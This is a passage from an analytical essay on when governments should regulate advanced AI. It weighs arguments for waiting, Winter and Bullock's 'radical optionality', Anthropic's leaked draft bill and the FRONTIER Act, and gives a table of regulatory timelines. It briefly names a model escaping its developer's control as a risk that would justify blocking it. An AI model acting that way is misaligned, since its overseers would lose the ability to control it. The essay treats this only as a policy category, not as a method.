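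Simple prohibitions take effect faster. The 2026 amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban dealt with an already visible harm and applied from 2 December, four months after the amendment entered into force.

At the seven-month doubling time METR originally estimated, AI's time horizon would double nine times in the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers, growing about 500-fold.

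### The case for holding back

Writers on technology policy call the gap between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*, and many assume that governments should close it. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that they should often leave it open. Like Pindyck's firm with an unbuilt factory, a regulator who waits has a real option, meaning that it can still act later. A new rule is therefore worth adopting now only if its benefits outweigh the lost flexibility as well as its other costs.

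Rinehart adds that AI is still regulated while lawmakers wait. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Companies often press for new laws anyway, because clear rules reduce their legal risk. He warns that a badly designed state law could leave everyone worse off than the legal uncertainty did.

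In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson doubts that new technologies usually need their own laws. He finds that people first admired inventions from the printing press to video games, then feared them, then legislated against them. He argues that general laws on fraud, injury and contracts already cover most of the harm, and that judges can apply them case by case. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies have the most influence over the resulting laws.

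He gives the example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. If an early AI law had the same effect, it would protect the largest labs from competition.

These arguments are convincing for harms that a court can put right, but not for a permanent loss of human control. Existing law also has gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

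Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Detection needs preparation too, because somebody must have access to the models, tests that work, and staff who understand the results. A regulator without these would learn little by waiting, and would find it hard to use the option it had kept open by waiting.

### Rules that are hard to undo

A legislature can repeal any law, but it may take years to act. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by the US Congress became law in 2023. They also describe a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

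Numbers written into a statute can become outdated just as quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

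Whether to legislate early depends partly on how long a mistaken rule would last. In the worked example, the harm is 300 and there are even odds that the danger is real. Suppose a needless rule costs 20 for each year it stays in force, while a needed one costs 100 whether it comes early or late. If the rule expires after two years unless legislators renew it, a false alarm costs 40, and legislating early is better if late action could prevent less than 87 percent of the harm. If the rule stays for eight years, a false alarm costs 160, and legislating early is better only if late action could prevent less than 47 percent. An expiry date therefore strengthens the case for an early law, though a useful rule will also lapse if legislators fail to renew it.

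Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Dickinson's account of *ossification* suggests that this advantage is limited in the United States, where rulemaking has acquired so many procedural steps over the decades that agencies often avoid revising their rules.

The EU's amendment, however, took only eight months from proposal to entry into force, so legislators can correct a law fairly quickly when enough of them want to. But the amendment mostly gave companies more time, and Raposo thinks it left the main problems in place.

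A law against regulation can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters feared 50 conflicting sets of rules. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress would have struggled to reverse the ban or replace it with federal rules. Someone who wants to keep options open therefore has a reason to oppose long bans on regulation as well as premature regulation.

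### Radical optionality

*Radical optionality* is Winter and Bullock's name for avoiding heavy rules now while building the information, expertise and legal authority to regulate later. It applies to governments the logic of paying a little early so that a large programme can start quickly. Their argument needs four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
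- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The necessary institutions take years to build.

Rinehart and Dickinson could accept the second assumption. They disagree with Winter and Bullock mainly about the last one, because someone who thinks existing agencies and courts can cope sees no need for years of preparation. If new institutions took only a few weeks to build, governments could wait for clear evidence before starting.

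Most of the measures gather information. Companies would report test results and security measures to a government office and publish whatever isn't sensitive. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. The burden can be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

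Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even when no company has broken the law. California's law protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only if they come from staff who work on such risks. Other measures include secure channels between agencies and allied governments, better protection of model weights, and permanent funding for the US government's testing centre. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's equivalent receives ten times as much money.

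They consider hiring the most important measure. Governments should employ more experts than they currently need, so they have enough in an emergency. One suggestion is a reserve corps of specialists from private companies.

The plan is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, and argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth paying for. That goes too far as a general rule, because the same money and experts might reduce the danger more elsewhere.

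### Objections to preparing without regulating

A libertarian might say that a government with a new power will start to find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that reporting duties and good staff are harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down.

They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan for the same reason. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries on an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need those powers in a real emergency. Flexible rules also leave more decisions to officials and fewer to voters.

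Another objection is that government capacity without rules suits the industry. Winter and Bullock are encouraged that no AI company opposed the basic idea of the reporting rule and that some have asked for audits. A critic could find this worrying instead, since a company can readily support a testing institute that has no power to stop a release. If a danger then appears, the government will understand it well but may still need a new law before it can act.

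The political will for that law may never appear. Winter and Bullock expect regulation to become politically inevitable once serious dangers emerge, and they doubt that a treaty or moratorium could pass now. But even preparation has struggled to win support. Congress has not seriously considered passing bills for a federal testing programme, and officials abandoned the reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence in June 2026, which makes it harder to build up expert staff there.

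A lack of political will does as much damage as a missed warning. Legislators could reduce this risk by passing rules now that take effect when a specified trigger occurs, so that the response needs no further vote. Winter and Bullock include such rules among their flexible tools, but legislators would still have to pass them while the danger seems remote.

### Powers that wait for proof

A government's ability to act depends heavily on what it must prove first. One example is a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. The risk must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon,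 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and that it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

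This power is useful only if the government can prove the danger early enough. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and then the department would have to prepare a case and a judge would have to hear it. Suppose evaluators find 80 percent of real dangers in time, the department can prove that half of those are imminent, and the court agrees in 90 percent of those cases. The government would then stop only 36 percent of dangerous models. Proving that a danger is imminent may be the hardest step, because by the time everyone can see that it is, there is little time left for a trial.

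The EU's rules allow earlier action. The AI Office doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is near before it acts against a company that has failed to take the required precautions. But companies with harmless models also bear the cost of those precautions.

One argument for Anthropic's stricter test is that a government that can block any model on thin evidence could use that power against companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic explains the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the proposal included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Hashim also considers the proposal better than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

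FRONTIER is a bipartisan bill from July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and regular risk assessments among its requirements, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft bill require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

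The draft bill would also be hard to strengthen once passed, because only Congress could tighten the rules. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override several state laws on advanced AI. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Slow steps and fast ones

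Some parts of a government's response take days and others take years. The table gives examples, several of them from outside AI.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, 2019 | 3 days |
| Emergency order | Italy's order against ChatGPT after a data leak, 2023 | 10 days |
| Hiring | Average time to fill a US federal post | About 100 days |
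| Amending a law | The EU's 2026 amendment, from proposal to force | 8 months |
| New testing body | Britain's AI taskforce, from its announcement to published test results | 13 months |
| Treaty | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, from signature to force | 16 months |
| Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, from signature to force | 4 years 3 months |
| Standards | First standard for the EU AI Act | 3 years 5 months |
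| New law | EU rules for general-purpose models, from proposal to enforcement | 5 years 3 months |
| Verification | Stronger nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme | About 6 years |

A government that started in December 2026 and took as long as the EU could enforce its rules in March 2032. That is more than four years too late if AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, but about six years early if it arrives in 2038, Ord's median date.

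These times can vary. Britain built a testing body in about a year because ministers gave it money and priority. A government can take much longer than 100 days to hire a whole team of AI specialists, whom private companies may pay many times more. Steps can also overlap, as when the European Commission requested standards before the AI Act was final.

Treaties probably vary most in how long they take. The table leaves out the talks before signature, which lasted more than a decade for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Signing is also easier than checking that others comply. International inspectors discovered Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, but their agency's board did not approve a model agreement for stronger inspections until 1997. Each country then had to accept it separately. An AI treaty would also need new inspection methods, because inspectors have far less experience with data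 centres than with uranium.

Emergency orders are fast because they rely on powers and staff that already exist. American regulators had decades of experience with aircraft, but they grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Italy's regulator needed ten days to act against ChatGPT, but the EU data protection law it used had taken more than six years to go from proposal to application.
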